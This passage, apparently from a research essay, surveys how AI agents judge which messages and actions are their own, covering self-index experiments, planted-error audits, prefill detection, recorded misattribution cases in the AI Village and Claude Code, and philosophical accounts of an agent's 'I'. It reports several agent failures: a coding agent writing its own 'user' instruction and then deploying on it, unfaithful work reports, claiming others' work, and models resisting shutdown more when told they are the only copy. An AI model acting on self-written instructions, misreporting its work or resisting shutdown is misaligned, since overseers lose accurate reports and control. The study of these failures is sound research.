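The researchers then asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered three answers: you (the AI assistant), the user, or the system. When Qwen3.8-27B answered immediately, it gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for other messages.

Seven of the 25 models recognised their own messages, and all seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two abilities were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. That calculation treats the models as independent, but several come from the same developer and some share an architecture, so the evidence is probably weaker than this figure implies. The standard for recognition is also lenient, since a model only has to answer "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other kinds.

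The table gives some of the rates that Li and colleagues report. Only the first seven models passed. The layers listed are those that carry the index at the point where the model begins its answer. All the models except MiMo, phi-4 and Moonlight reasoned in writing before answering.

| Model | Layers with the self-index | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for user or system messages, whichever is higher |
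| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 of 36 | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 of 24 | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 48 of 48 | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19 of 45 | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 32 of 32 | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% |
| phi-4 | 35 of 40 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 of 60 | 3% | 0% |
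| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0 of 27 | 66% | 59% |

A model can have the index but barely use it when answering the question. GLM-4.6V-Flash has the index at every layer but identified only 9% of its assistant messages as its own. Moonlight made the opposite error and identified most messages of every kind as its own.

Some of the low rates may come from opening the conversations with the message under test, since an assistant message does not normally come first. When the researchers put a user's request before it, Gemma-4-31B acquired an index and recognised its own messages, as did DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose template had not allowed the first version of the test. In this order, five of 17 models recognised their own messages, and again none did so without an index.

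Size and general ability do not explain which models pass. The seven that pass include a model with 9 billion parameters, while five models with 27 to 36 billion lack the index in the main test. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B lack the index but have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B, which has it, so the difference must come from training. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the index may develop when a model learns by trial and error inside an agent harness, where it does better if it keeps its own records apart from everything else.

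### Removing and creating the claim

A correlation across 25 models doesn't show that a model uses the index to answer, so the team edited the states directly in six of the seven models, testing Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which assistant and user versions of the same text differed most. They then ran an assistant message through the model, replacing only its values along those directions with the values from the user version.

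After this edit, the models answered "you" for at most 7% of their own messages. The reverse edit, which gave a user message the values of an assistant message, made every model claim some user messages as its own. It closed 65% of the gap between the two kinds of message in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, but only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing eight random directions instead had little effect. Under every edit, the models could still report the last number in the message at least 93% of the time, so the edits had not simply damaged their processing of the text.

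The same edits also affected a task in which nobody asked the model who wrote a message. In a number-guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number. The model was supposed to wait for a guess if that message was its own and make a guess if it was the user's. In all 100 games, gpt-oss-120b stopped acting as the one with the secret when the index was removed from its own message. Removing the index had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, but adding it to a user's message made that model take the wrong role in up to a quarter of games. Some models seem to have other ways of working out whose turn it is.

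The index depends on more than the word "assistant". Qwen3.8's template puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message. When the researchers left this block out, the model's rate of "you" without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10, even though the message still had the assistant tag. With reasoning, it still claimed 63% of the messages as its own. The two gpt-oss models also get extra formatting from their template, but hiding it reduced their claims much less. For some models, a harness that rebuilds an old conversation slightly wrongly could change whether the model says it wrote the assistant messages.

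Formatting can also affect how a model describes itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) gave small tuned models the same prompts with and without their chat template. Without it, they mostly reverted to describing themselves as an untuned model would, often claiming to have a human life. Removing the template changed their answers more than any rewording of the question did. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

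### The same mistake under another name

A tag can affect an agent's work even if the agent never has to say who wrote anything. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the record of a model's reasoning. They kept the problems on which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning and name any mistake. In some runs they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, as tool output, or in a system message with a "memory" tag.

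The models called the claim wrong far more often when it seemed to come from somewhere else. Llama-3.3-70B identified none of the arithmetic mistakes that appeared only in its own reasoning, but 87% of them when they also appeared in a memory block. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 17% to 70%. The team tested nine models on arithmetic or logic problems, in 12 combinations of model and problem type with about 30 problems each. In ten of the 12, at least one of the outside roles produced a significant increase, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models had already identified 67% and 77% of the mistakes when these appeared only in their own reasoning.

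Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 17% to 23%, so the attention that repetition draws to a claim seems to explain little of the effect. Another control is less favourable to the researchers' conclusion that the role is what matters. Plain brackets or a neutral wrapper around the repeated claim raised the rate to between 33% and 40%. A system message with the meaningless tag "xqzy" raised it to 30%, and only a meaningful tag such as "memory" or "retrieved" took it much higher. The system role by itself therefore seems to have added nothing for this model. Wording that presented the claim as a separate item from some recognisable source mattered more.

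The outside roles also did not significantly change how often the models reached the correct final answer. Llama and Qwen did so in 70% to 77% of cases even when they said nothing about the planted mistake, often by working around it. However, on problems that Qwen2.5-72B could solve, it adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time and one from an outside source at most 3% of the time.

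These experiments measure how a model treats a claim, without asking the model who made it. The model never wrote the planted claims, so any reluctance to criticise them must come from their position in the record. Phi-4, which hardly ever answers "you" in Li's test, identified 67 to 80 percentage points more of the mistakes when they were presented as coming from outside. A model may therefore give special treatment to text in its own role without being able to say that the text is its own. If A made an error before handing over, B might be less likely to mention it when the harness passes on A's messages unchanged than when it presents them as agent_A's.

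### Words put in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey looked for something besides the tag. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in their answer with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually said that it was an accident.

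Lindsey then repeated the test after planting the idea of bread in the model's activations. This involves recording the activations when a model is about to talk about bread, subtracting its average activations for other words, and adding the result while the model processes the sentence. The word "bread" still appeared nowhere in the text before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident much less often, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Planting an unrelated word, or planting "bread" only after the answer, did not have this effect. The model's judgment apparently depended on whether its earlier processing had been leading up to that word.

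Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls such abilities "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 noticed and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated that experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, and found that the models could often tell that something was unusual without being able to say what. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models notice planted concepts best in their trained assistant persona, so even this ability is partly tied to that role.

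The bread experiment is weaker evidence about authorship than it may seem, because the models disowned only the intention to say "bread". Lindsey's question gave them no way to deny having said it. Someone who calls a remark an accident still accepts that he made it. Similarly, if B told the engineer that it had deleted the table by accident, it would still be claiming A's deletion as its own.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer a prompt and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of the answer. For instance, they asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". In five such cases, the model gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone else had. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's message with those from a different prompt, "Describe haggis". The text of the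 conversation was unchanged, but the model no longer attributed the beginning to someone else in four of the five cases, and its probability fell to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse swap made it attribute its own answers to someone else.

The model seems to work out whether an answer was its own only when it has to report. G. and Lindsey could make the swap after the model had finished the answer and still change its verdict, so the model had not marked the answer as its own while producing it. In effect, it went back to the user's message and checked whether it would have been likely to give that answer.

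They also found a second, less deliberate sign of recognition. When a trained model processes its own earlier output, it is more certain of the next token than when it processes another model's answer to the same prompt. The assistant tag also increases its certainty, and each has an effect without the other. The increase for a model's own text is close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. But the directions in the activations that track this certainty don't affect the model's judgment of whether someone wrote its answer for it. All the models in this study are much less capable than current ones, and none was working as an agent.

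### Recognising a style

Agents usually have to deal with long stretches of sensible work rather than a single strange word, and the best clue that someone else did the work may be how that person writes or solves problems. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent closed models, as well as open ones, notice output that isn't theirs. They began with harmless preferences. If a model always chose indie games over blockbusters, they gave it reasoning or a reply in which it chose blockbusters, and later asked whether any of its earlier output had come from somebody else.

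Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned text it had produced, but it missed most of the text the researchers had inserted. It detected about 35% of insertions when the inserted text was reasoning, and only about 9% when it was a complete earlier reply, the case most like a handoff. With more explanation and time to reason, it detected up to 95% of the inserted reasoning. Even when the model said the text was its own, it often went back to its usual preference, so its behaviour did not always match what it said about authorship.

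Language models detect insertions largely by their style. Claude models detected more of the inserted reasoning when a different model had rephrased it, and less when the researchers had imitated the model's own responses. In longer records of work, models relied on cues that had little to do with authorship. Opus 4.5 could tell its own programming sessions from other models' fairly well but was close to guessing on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 did better on chats. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to claim a programming session if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly all the programming sessions, including most of its own successful ones. Some of the apparent skill came from hidden formatting that the test software had left in GPT-5.2's messages.

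In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues replaced single messages in existing conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had tampered with each message. The best model, Opus 4.6, rated a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers just asked them to continue the conversation, the models almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever objected unprompted.

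Llama-3.1-70B seems to recognise as its own whatever sounds like its usual assistant voice, whether or not it wrote the text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked the model whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries, with no tags showing the author. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. But it gave about the same probability for summaries by its base model, the version not yet trained as an assistant. When it had written the summaries as a pirate, the probability was only 0.05, compared with 0.89 when it had written them as a librarian. An agent whose instructions give it a manner very different from its usual one might therefore fail to recognise its own messages.

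*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell if they had written various texts. Most scored below 90%, which they could presumably have scored by always answering "no", since each had written about a tenth of the texts. When asked which of the ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance.

### When the other agent is the same model

Of these clues, only the tag is likely to help B if A runs on the same weights. Both instances have the same usual style. The check that G. and Lindsey found in Llama compares an answer with activations that a model can recompute from the text, and B would compute the same activations as A if it had the same history. A's deletion request would then seem exactly as likely to B as it had to A. Even if B could recognise the model's output perfectly, it would learn only that some instance of the model had produced the request.

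If A ran on a different model, B could have more clues that A's messages were not its own. But in the tests by Wang and colleagues, models seldom used such clues unless someone asked them to look for insertions. So if B's model uses the tag at all, B will probably accept A's competent, ordinary messages as its own, unless something else in the context, such as the record of a handoff, indicates otherwise.

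How reliably it would do so depends on the model. Among the open models, the tag was nearly enough by itself for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning, but it had much less influence on EXAONE, and 18 of the 25 failed Li's main test. Those 18 might still tell an engineer "I deleted the table" because a first-person reply is the natural way to continue the conversation. A multiple-choice question about a ledger page doesn't show whether they would.

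The effect of the tag alone is unknown for closed models such as Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Li and colleagues tested none of them, and outsiders cannot examine or edit their internal states. The closed models in Wang's tests sometimes disowned assistant messages, so the tag does not always determine whether they treat a message as their own. But those tests did not move the same message from one role to another. Anyone with access to such a model could at least ask it Li's question about authorship, because that part of the test requires only the model's answers.

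## Recorded cases of agents mistaking who did what

If B answers the engineer's question about the orders table wrongly, it may be claiming a deletion that A made or denying one it made itself. Only the first error tests the immunity thesis.

The thesis concerns only judgments of the form "I was F", and the only mistake it rules out is taking someone else for oneself. An agent would make this mistake if it claimed a deletion that someone else had made. If it disowned its own deletion, it would be making a different kind of judgment, such as "The user did it", and nobody holds that judgments about other people are immune. Similarly, a man who hears an old recording of himself and says, "That's my brother singing," has misidentified the singer. He may add, "I never sang that," which is about himself and also false, but he says it because he has failed to recognise himself. For the same reason,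 the patient R.B. would not have refuted the thesis even if he had concluded that his memories of the beach were a stranger's.

### Claiming what another agent did

Few cases of claiming are well documented. Google warned that an agent will take inherited messages for its own, but gave no figures. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies agents' false reports but has no category for mistakes about which agent did the work. It found 28 claims, 8.3% of the total, that attributed evidence wrongly. Three were wrong about where some information came from, 13 about what the agent had edited, and 12 about which version of a program contained the work.

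The clearest case involves two different models in the AI Village, whose agents were writing Substack blogs on 27 November 2025. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) quotes their shared chat. Davis had commented on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, asking whether Opus worried about being too gullible, and Opus mentioned the question in the chat at 10:29. At 10:41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that, "As I mentioned earlier", Davis had asked a thoughtful question "on my Substack", and that it would now reply. Sonnet had not mentioned the question earlier, and the comment was on Opus's blog.

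Sonnet was right that one of the agents had mentioned the question and that Davis had put it to one of them, but it seems to have been wrong about which agent. "As I mentioned earlier" may be little more than a stock phrase, but Sonnet evidently believed the comment was on its own blog, because it then searched all four of its posts. Judging by the timing, it probably got the idea from Opus's message.

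When the search failed, Sonnet announced at 10:54 that the comment apparently did not exist, even though the same message cited Opus's report of having answered it. Sonnet could have concluded that the comment was on another agent's blog. It instead gave up its correct belief that the comment existed, along with its mistaken belief about where it was.

Davis describes two similar confusions. Claude Opus 4.1 mistook itself for Opus 4.5 and wrote its own post in response to the comment. Claude Haiku 4.5 published a post about being new to the Village on the day Opus 4.5 joined. Davis thinks it copied the post from Opus 4.5's introduction, and that the models cannot consistently use sizes and version numbers to tell one Claude from another. Instances of a single model might have even more trouble telling each other apart, but these cases do not show that.

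*My Memory Lies to Me (And Yours Might Too)*, a post by sami openlife written in the voice of an agent, is weaker evidence. The narrator describes telling its user that it had written a popular post on MoltBook, a discussion site that agents use. Another agent had written the post, and the narrator had only commented on it four times. No log accompanies the story, and the narrator's explanation, that effort spent on a text came to feel like authorship, is a guess. The MoltBook post's 653 upvotes may also have contributed to the mistake. Wang and colleagues found that some models more readily claim successful programming sessions as their own, and suggest that a model may be assigning credit as well as detecting authorship. The twins who claimed every disputed achievement had the same bias.

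### A test of claimed experiences

*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) counts it as a violation when an agent claims an experience that its recorded history does not contain. The test uses pairs of invented people with the same public profile but different pasts. In one example, two women called Mara are both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana, but only one has lived in Kyoto. If someone asks the other where she found the best matcha there, a model that has only her profile may describe a tea shop.

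He and Yu prove a limit on how well such a model can do. Suppose that $m$ histories share one profile, and that no answer to a given question is right for more than one of them. A model that has only the profile will answer in the same way whichever history it is supposed to have. If $p_i$ is the probability that its answer is right for history $i$, these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

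$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m}{m} \le \frac{1}{m}$$

For a pair, the average is at most one half. The argument also applies to a fork if the harness adds nothing to the shared history. A and B then have identical contexts, so each claims the deletion with the same probability $p$. A, which made the deletion, is right with probability $p$, and B is right with probability $1 - p$, so their average accuracy is one half however capable the model is.

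He and Yu plan about 10,000 questions on 25 pairs. So far they have run a pilot with two pairs, asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 up to 22 questions under each of nine conditions. On the questions that distinguish the members of a pair, neither model gave the right answer when it had only the profile. With access to the person's history, both were right 88% to 100% of the time. In one profile-only condition, 8.3% of Opus 5's answers fitted the other member of the pair. Neither model gave such answers in the other conditions.

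The models did less well at rejecting false suggestions about their past. Even with the full history in context, GPT-5.6 Sol failed both questions of this kind and Opus 5 failed one of the two. But these failures may not be false memories, because a model also fails if it answers "I don't know" where the test requires a denial. He and Yu define a separate rate for how often a model affirms a false memory, but their results table does not include it.

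The test also measures misidentification poorly. The harness never shows a model the history of the other member of the pair, so an answer could only fit the other Mara by coincidence. A model that describes a tea shop it never visited is making something up, like an agent that reports deleting a table nobody deleted.

### Two copies with linked memories

In the experiment in *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026), the agent answering does receive the other agent's information. Two copies of a model each read a private card with a priority for choosing a delivery service, which might be speed on one card and reliability on the other. Xu then gave one copy, the receiver, access to the activations its partner had cached while reading the partner's card, and asked the receiver which priority it had been assigned at the start. The cache records each token's position but not which copy it came from. Xu placed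 the partner's cache either at the same positions as the receiver's own text or just before it, since existing systems use both arrangements.

| How the partner's information arrived | Qwen3-4B claimed the partner's priority | Llama-3.1-8B claimed the partner's priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cache at the same positions | 49% | 49% |
| Cache placed in front | 5% | 43% |
| Unsigned text message | 15% | 0% |
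| Text message signed with the partner's name | 0% | 0% |

Without any link, neither model ever claimed the wrong priority. The partner's card named the partner, but this did not protect the receiver from the mistake when it got the card as a cache. Text messages signed with the partner's name did protect it, though the signature may not be the only reason, because the messages were also shorter than the caches and arrived after the receiver's own card.

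The receiver seems to have lost track of whose priority was whose, although these errors look like misidentifications because someone else had been assigned the priority it claimed as its own. When Xu swapped the two priorities between the copies, whichever had won before still tended to win. With the caches at the same positions, the receiver correctly named its partner's priority in only 17% of answers in Qwen and 41% in Llama. Asked whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own, Qwen answered yes almost as often when Xu had linked a copy of its own memory as when the memory was another participant's, so its answers could not have warned anyone of the mistake. Both models are small, and the question was about an assignment they had received, not something they had done.

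### Taking over a user's idea

An agent may also present a user's idea as its own. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took tasks from existing tests of AI models and added a confident but wrong suggestion to the user's request. Scores fell in all but one combination of model and test, by as much as 46.7%.

For a set of software bugs, Wu and colleagues also checked whom the agents credited with the wrong suggestion. A language model extracted every claim that an agent attributed to someone, with words such as "I think" or "the user suggested", and judged whether the claim took up or evaluated that suggestion. To estimate the baseline rate of matches, they repeated this on the same tasks without the suggestion. When the user had made the suggestion, the rate of first-person attribution more than doubled in both models they examined.

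In one case, the user blamed a method called "stack" in data-handling software. Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself." The context did not mislabel the suggestion, which was in the user's own message.

Xu cites a similar result in people, who took turns naming members of a category and later recalled some of their partners' items as their own. But the agents may partly have been echoing the wording of the wrong suggestions, which the generator was instructed to begin with "I think". Also, if an agent has accepted the user's idea, "I think the fault is in stack" is true. Only a claim about where the idea came from would be false, and even "My initial thought was to change stack" may be true if the agent's first thought was to agree. So the doubling shows that agents often fail to credit the user, but not that they mistake the user's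 thinking for their own.

### Crediting one's own message to the user

The best-known reports of disowning come from *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026), in which the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes two incidents, with screenshots. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude Code for the five worst errors in a draft article. It listed them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft. When Dwyer challenged it, Claude replied that the instruction "was your message!" In the second, Claude asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, adding that it would check the missing routes by hand.

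Other users have reported similar cases. In a LessWrong post, Young describes Claude Code monitoring training runs and occasionally sending itself a message labelled as the human's, which it then obeyed. One person replied with a case in which Claude asked whether to save some changes, answered its own question with "Yes, please commit" and started work. When the user denied typing this, Claude agreed and stopped, but said only that the message had "appeared as if it came from you", not that it had written the message itself.

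Dwyer returned to the subject in April in *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), and blamed the harness, which seemed to be labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user. If so, Claude was reading its record correctly when it said "that was your message", but the record was wrong. Readers objected that similar things happen with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT. Dwyer added their doubts to the article and noted that the problem tends to occur when a conversation has nearly filled the model's context.

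Some evidence supports blaming the harness. sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) analyzes 88 of one person's Claude Code sessions, which contained 17,305 entries under the "user" role. A human had plausibly typed only 13.3% of them. Most of the rest were tool results or text inserted by Claude Code, so the model could infer little from the role about whether a person had written an entry. Labeling such text properly has since become easier. According to LiteLLM (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, was the first model to accept "system" messages mid-conversation.

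Anthropic found faults in the Claude Code harness that spring. One made Claude seem forgetful because the harness kept deleting its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour (Willison, 2026). But Anthropic introduced that fault on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April, so it cannot explain what Dwyer saw in January. The fault also deleted text rather than attributing any to the user.

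*Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026) reports the same behaviour in Cursor, a different coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.7, so the model is probably at least partly responsible. A language model can continue either side of a conversation, and in all these cases it seems to have written the user's next line. The screenshots don't show whether the harness then tagged that line "assistant" or "user". If the tag was "assistant", Claude misread its own record despite whatever self-index it has. If it was "user", the harness gave Claude a false record. To find out, someone would have to check the raw text that the harness sent to the model, which Wang and colleagues also recommend for tests of authorship.

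### Messages that an agent did not remember sending

In the AI Village, agents have disowned messages because they had no memory of them. The morning Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on the wrong blog, Opus 4.5 had already answered it. Davis recounts that Opus 4.5 took Sonnet's report seriously, misread Substack's page as showing no reply, and decided that it had hallucinated its answer. It posted a second answer and wrote an article about its supposed mistake that mentioned finding an earlier reply it had "no memory of writing".

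A more elaborate case followed in August 2026. The observer floomf2653 describes it in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, which links to recordings of the Village and warns that its times are approximate. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market, and other users wanted it to repay a lender called Bayesian. At about 2:24 pm on 6 August, one of them asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send Bayesian everything it had. Opus 4.5 passed this on and repeated it to another user, aydi. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told two of the people involved but not aydi.

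At 9:42 the next morning, Opus 4.5 read a message from aydi offering to help with the repayment, and found it suspicious. It looked at what it had written to aydi the day before and thought, "I don't remember sending those specific messages." It wondered whether someone had hacked its account. GLM-5.2, an agent responsible for the others' well-being, accepted that there had been an impersonation, and three of the agents included the impersonation in a draft article.

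According to the observer, the recordings show Opus 4.5 sending the messages. It is less certain why Opus 4.5 doubted them. The observer thinks it was because GLM-5.2 had by then persuaded the agents that the requests for repayment were a pressure campaign, so a message from Opus 4.5 supporting repayment no longer made sense to it. Someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account the previous afternoon, so it was reasonable to suspect hacking.

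The way the Village stores memories probably contributed. Its agents start each session from their notes, so unless Opus 4.5 had noted what it told aydi, its only record the next day was the conversation on the website. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports a related problem in May, when Claude Opus 4.7 sent the same feedback to other agents twice. It had not checked the record for its own earlier messages, although its notes included an instruction to do so.

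## Who "I" refers to when an agent runs as many instances

Suppose again that A sent the command that deleted the orders table, and B tells the engineer, "I deleted it." If "I" refers to B, as we would naturally assume, the report is false. But if it refers to the weights that A and B share, or to the whole team of agents working on the database, the report is true, because the weights or the team did delete the table. Similarly, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that Davis had commented on "my Substack," it was wrong if "my" referred only to Sonnet, but right if it referred to all the Claude models in the Village.

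People rarely have to ask who "I" refers to, because a person's body, memories and character normally stay together. An agent's model, history and character often don't, because a harness can give one agent's history to another, run one character on several models, or run one model as several characters.

An agent's "I" can refer to something even if the agent has no experiences. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, allows that the word may refer to a model, a service, a character, a session or a role in the conversation, and objects only to concluding that whatever it refers to is conscious. Šekrst questions whether the word refers to the machine at all. Before its training as an assistant, the small model OLMo 2 produced about 6 passages in which an AI spoke as "I" for every 100 that described an AI from the outside. After the training, it produced 195 for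 every 100. But when Šekrst asked the trained model for its own diary, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts.

Šekrst does not argue against the view that an assistant's "I" refers to the deployed system, whatever that system later says about itself. This view suits agents well because B's answer about the table can be right or wrong about a real system the engineer has to manage. But a deployed system has several parts, and "I" could refer to any of them.

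### What the engineer is talking to

The engineer's "you" and B's "I" should refer to the same thing, so we can investigate what B's "I" refers to by asking what the engineer is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), his standards are that the entity should be a single system that actually processes the user's messages, persists through the conversation, and has the reasonably coherent beliefs and desires it appears to have.

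The hardware does not meet these standards, because a service may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. Chalmers rejects the model itself, as defined by its weights, because it is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations for any one set of beliefs and desires to fit.

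Even so, "I" sometimes clearly refers to the weights. "I was trained on text from before last year" is true of the weights but false of an instance that started this morning. Some models may also treat copies of their weights as themselves. Palisade Research found that models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they read that the computer hosted "the only copy of you".

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever chips run it. Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and that this link is too thin for anything like a mind to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model's attention mechanism provides a much richer link. As the model processes each token, it stores "keys", which indicate what information is available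 there, and "values", which contain the information. At each later token, it uses the values whose keys are most relevant to the current computation. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 of these connections (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens), and each carries a list of 128 numbers.

These connections make far more available to the next step than the words alone would. But the same weights can recompute the keys and values from the same words, so Birch could reply that only the transcript and the weights still link the steps.

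Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Services sometimes switch models during a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a reasoning model, and he wants an account on which the user is still talking to the same individual afterwards. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, a new individual takes over when the model switches, because the new model cannot use the old model's keys and values.

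On the thread view, B's claim is true after an ordinary handoff. B has taken over the conversation in which A deleted the table, so the engineer is still talking to the individual that deleted it. In its warning about inherited messages, Google treats such a claim as a mistake, which assumes that the agent is something narrower than the thread.

### Characters and teams

The word "I" might also refer to a persona, the character a model presents. Beckmann and Butlin argue that personas have a real basis inside models. A model trained only to write insecure code can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, as if it had taken on the character of a villain. Researchers have also found directions in the activations that correspond to such characters. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the individual might be a persona within one conversation or a persona of the model as a whole. If it is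 a persona of the whole model, and A and B both present themselves as Claude, then B's "I" refers to Claude, and Claude deleted the table.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib begin *How to Count AIs* by asking which AI to hold liable when something goes wrong. In their opening story, a man lets his AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The smallest agents no longer exist, and no agent admits to being the one that approved the connection.

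Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals. A penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with the agent's goals, so the law needs to identify groups of instances that pursue a coherent set of goals. They would let such groups run a new kind of company that has a human owner and must attach a digital certificate to everything it does. Courts already hold companies responsible for harm even when nobody knows which employee caused it. B's "I deleted it" would then be like a shop assistant saying "We sent your parcel on Tuesday" about a parcel a colleague packed.

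This is a good reason to treat a team as one agent when assigning liability, but a weaker reason to think that "I" refers to the team. The shop assistant says "we", and would be lying if he said "I packed it myself." Goals are also hard to observe because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Another possibility is that nothing settles the referent in advance. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *The Artificial Self*, which Hao and Ho (2026) summarise in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. Douglas and colleagues list the identities a model could adopt, including its instance, weights, persona and lineage, the system built around it, and a collective of agents. They argue that changing the identity can change the model's behaviour as much as changing its goals. Their experiments set the identity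 through the model's instructions. Similarly, a harness may identify a subagent as "/root/reviewer", which gives the subagent a reason to use "I" for that instance alone.

The table shows whether B's statement "I deleted the orders table" is true on each reading.

| What "I" refers to | B reads A's entry in a shared log | B takes over A's conversation | A starts B as a fork after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
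| The instance | False | False | False |
| The thread | False | True | Disputed |
| A persona of the whole model | True if A has the same persona | True if A has the same persona | True if A has the same persona |
| The weights | True if A runs the same model | True if A runs the same model | True |
| The team | True if A is in it | True if A is in it | True |

Beckmann and Butlin report Murray Shanahan's suggestion that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with context. That seems right, and the context here favours taking "I" to mean one running copy. The engineer probably wants to know which copy sent the command, to check what else it did or to stop it. If "I" referred to the weights, every copy could correctly claim the deletion, and the answer wouldn't help the engineer. Even on that reading, B would be mistaken if it added that it had run the command at 14:02 in its own session.

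### Salje's three thinkers

"I" may be less definite than it seems, even for people. Salje argues this from the case of Larry, who has Earl's memory of the Sagrada Familia and judges, "I was in the Sagrada Familia." She accepts the common view that a first-person thought refers to whoever thinks it, and she agrees with Evans that the memory presents the visit to Larry as his own. But this does not settle whom Larry's "I" refers to unless we know who counts as the thinker.

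Philosophers have described the thinker as the one who produces the thought, controls it or grasps it, among other things. In ordinary life, all these descriptions fit the same person. John Campbell separated them to make sense of a delusion in schizophrenia, in which patients believe that someone else has put thoughts into their minds. Campbell argues that this is not a contradiction. The patient owns the thought in that he is aware of it from within, but he believes that someone else formed it. Building on this, Salje distinguishes three roles:

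- The *entertainer* can ascribe the thought to himself just by introspection.
- The *author* is the person whose mental history gave the thought its content.
- The *neural thinker* is the person whose brain physically sustains the thought.

If the thinker is the entertainer, "I" refers to Larry. He has never been to Barcelona, so his judgment is false. Salje agrees with Evans that Larry has not misidentified anyone, because the memory gave him grounds only for a judgment about himself. He has made an ordinary mistake about what he has done.

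If the thinker is the author, "I" refers to Earl, because Earl's visit gave the memory its content. Earl was there, so the judgment is true and contains no error. One might object that people partly reconstruct their memories, so Larry's mood and knowledge help shape what he remembers. Salje replies that these influences may change the details, but the claim "I was in the Sagrada Familia" still comes entirely from Earl.

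This reading makes Larry's "I" hard to reason with. Suppose he also thinks, "I have a dentist's appointment on Tuesday." He could not combine the two thoughts to conclude that someone with an appointment on Tuesday has been in the Sagrada Familia, because "I" refers to Earl in the first thought and to Larry in the second. Salje accepts that such inferences can fail and calls this striking.

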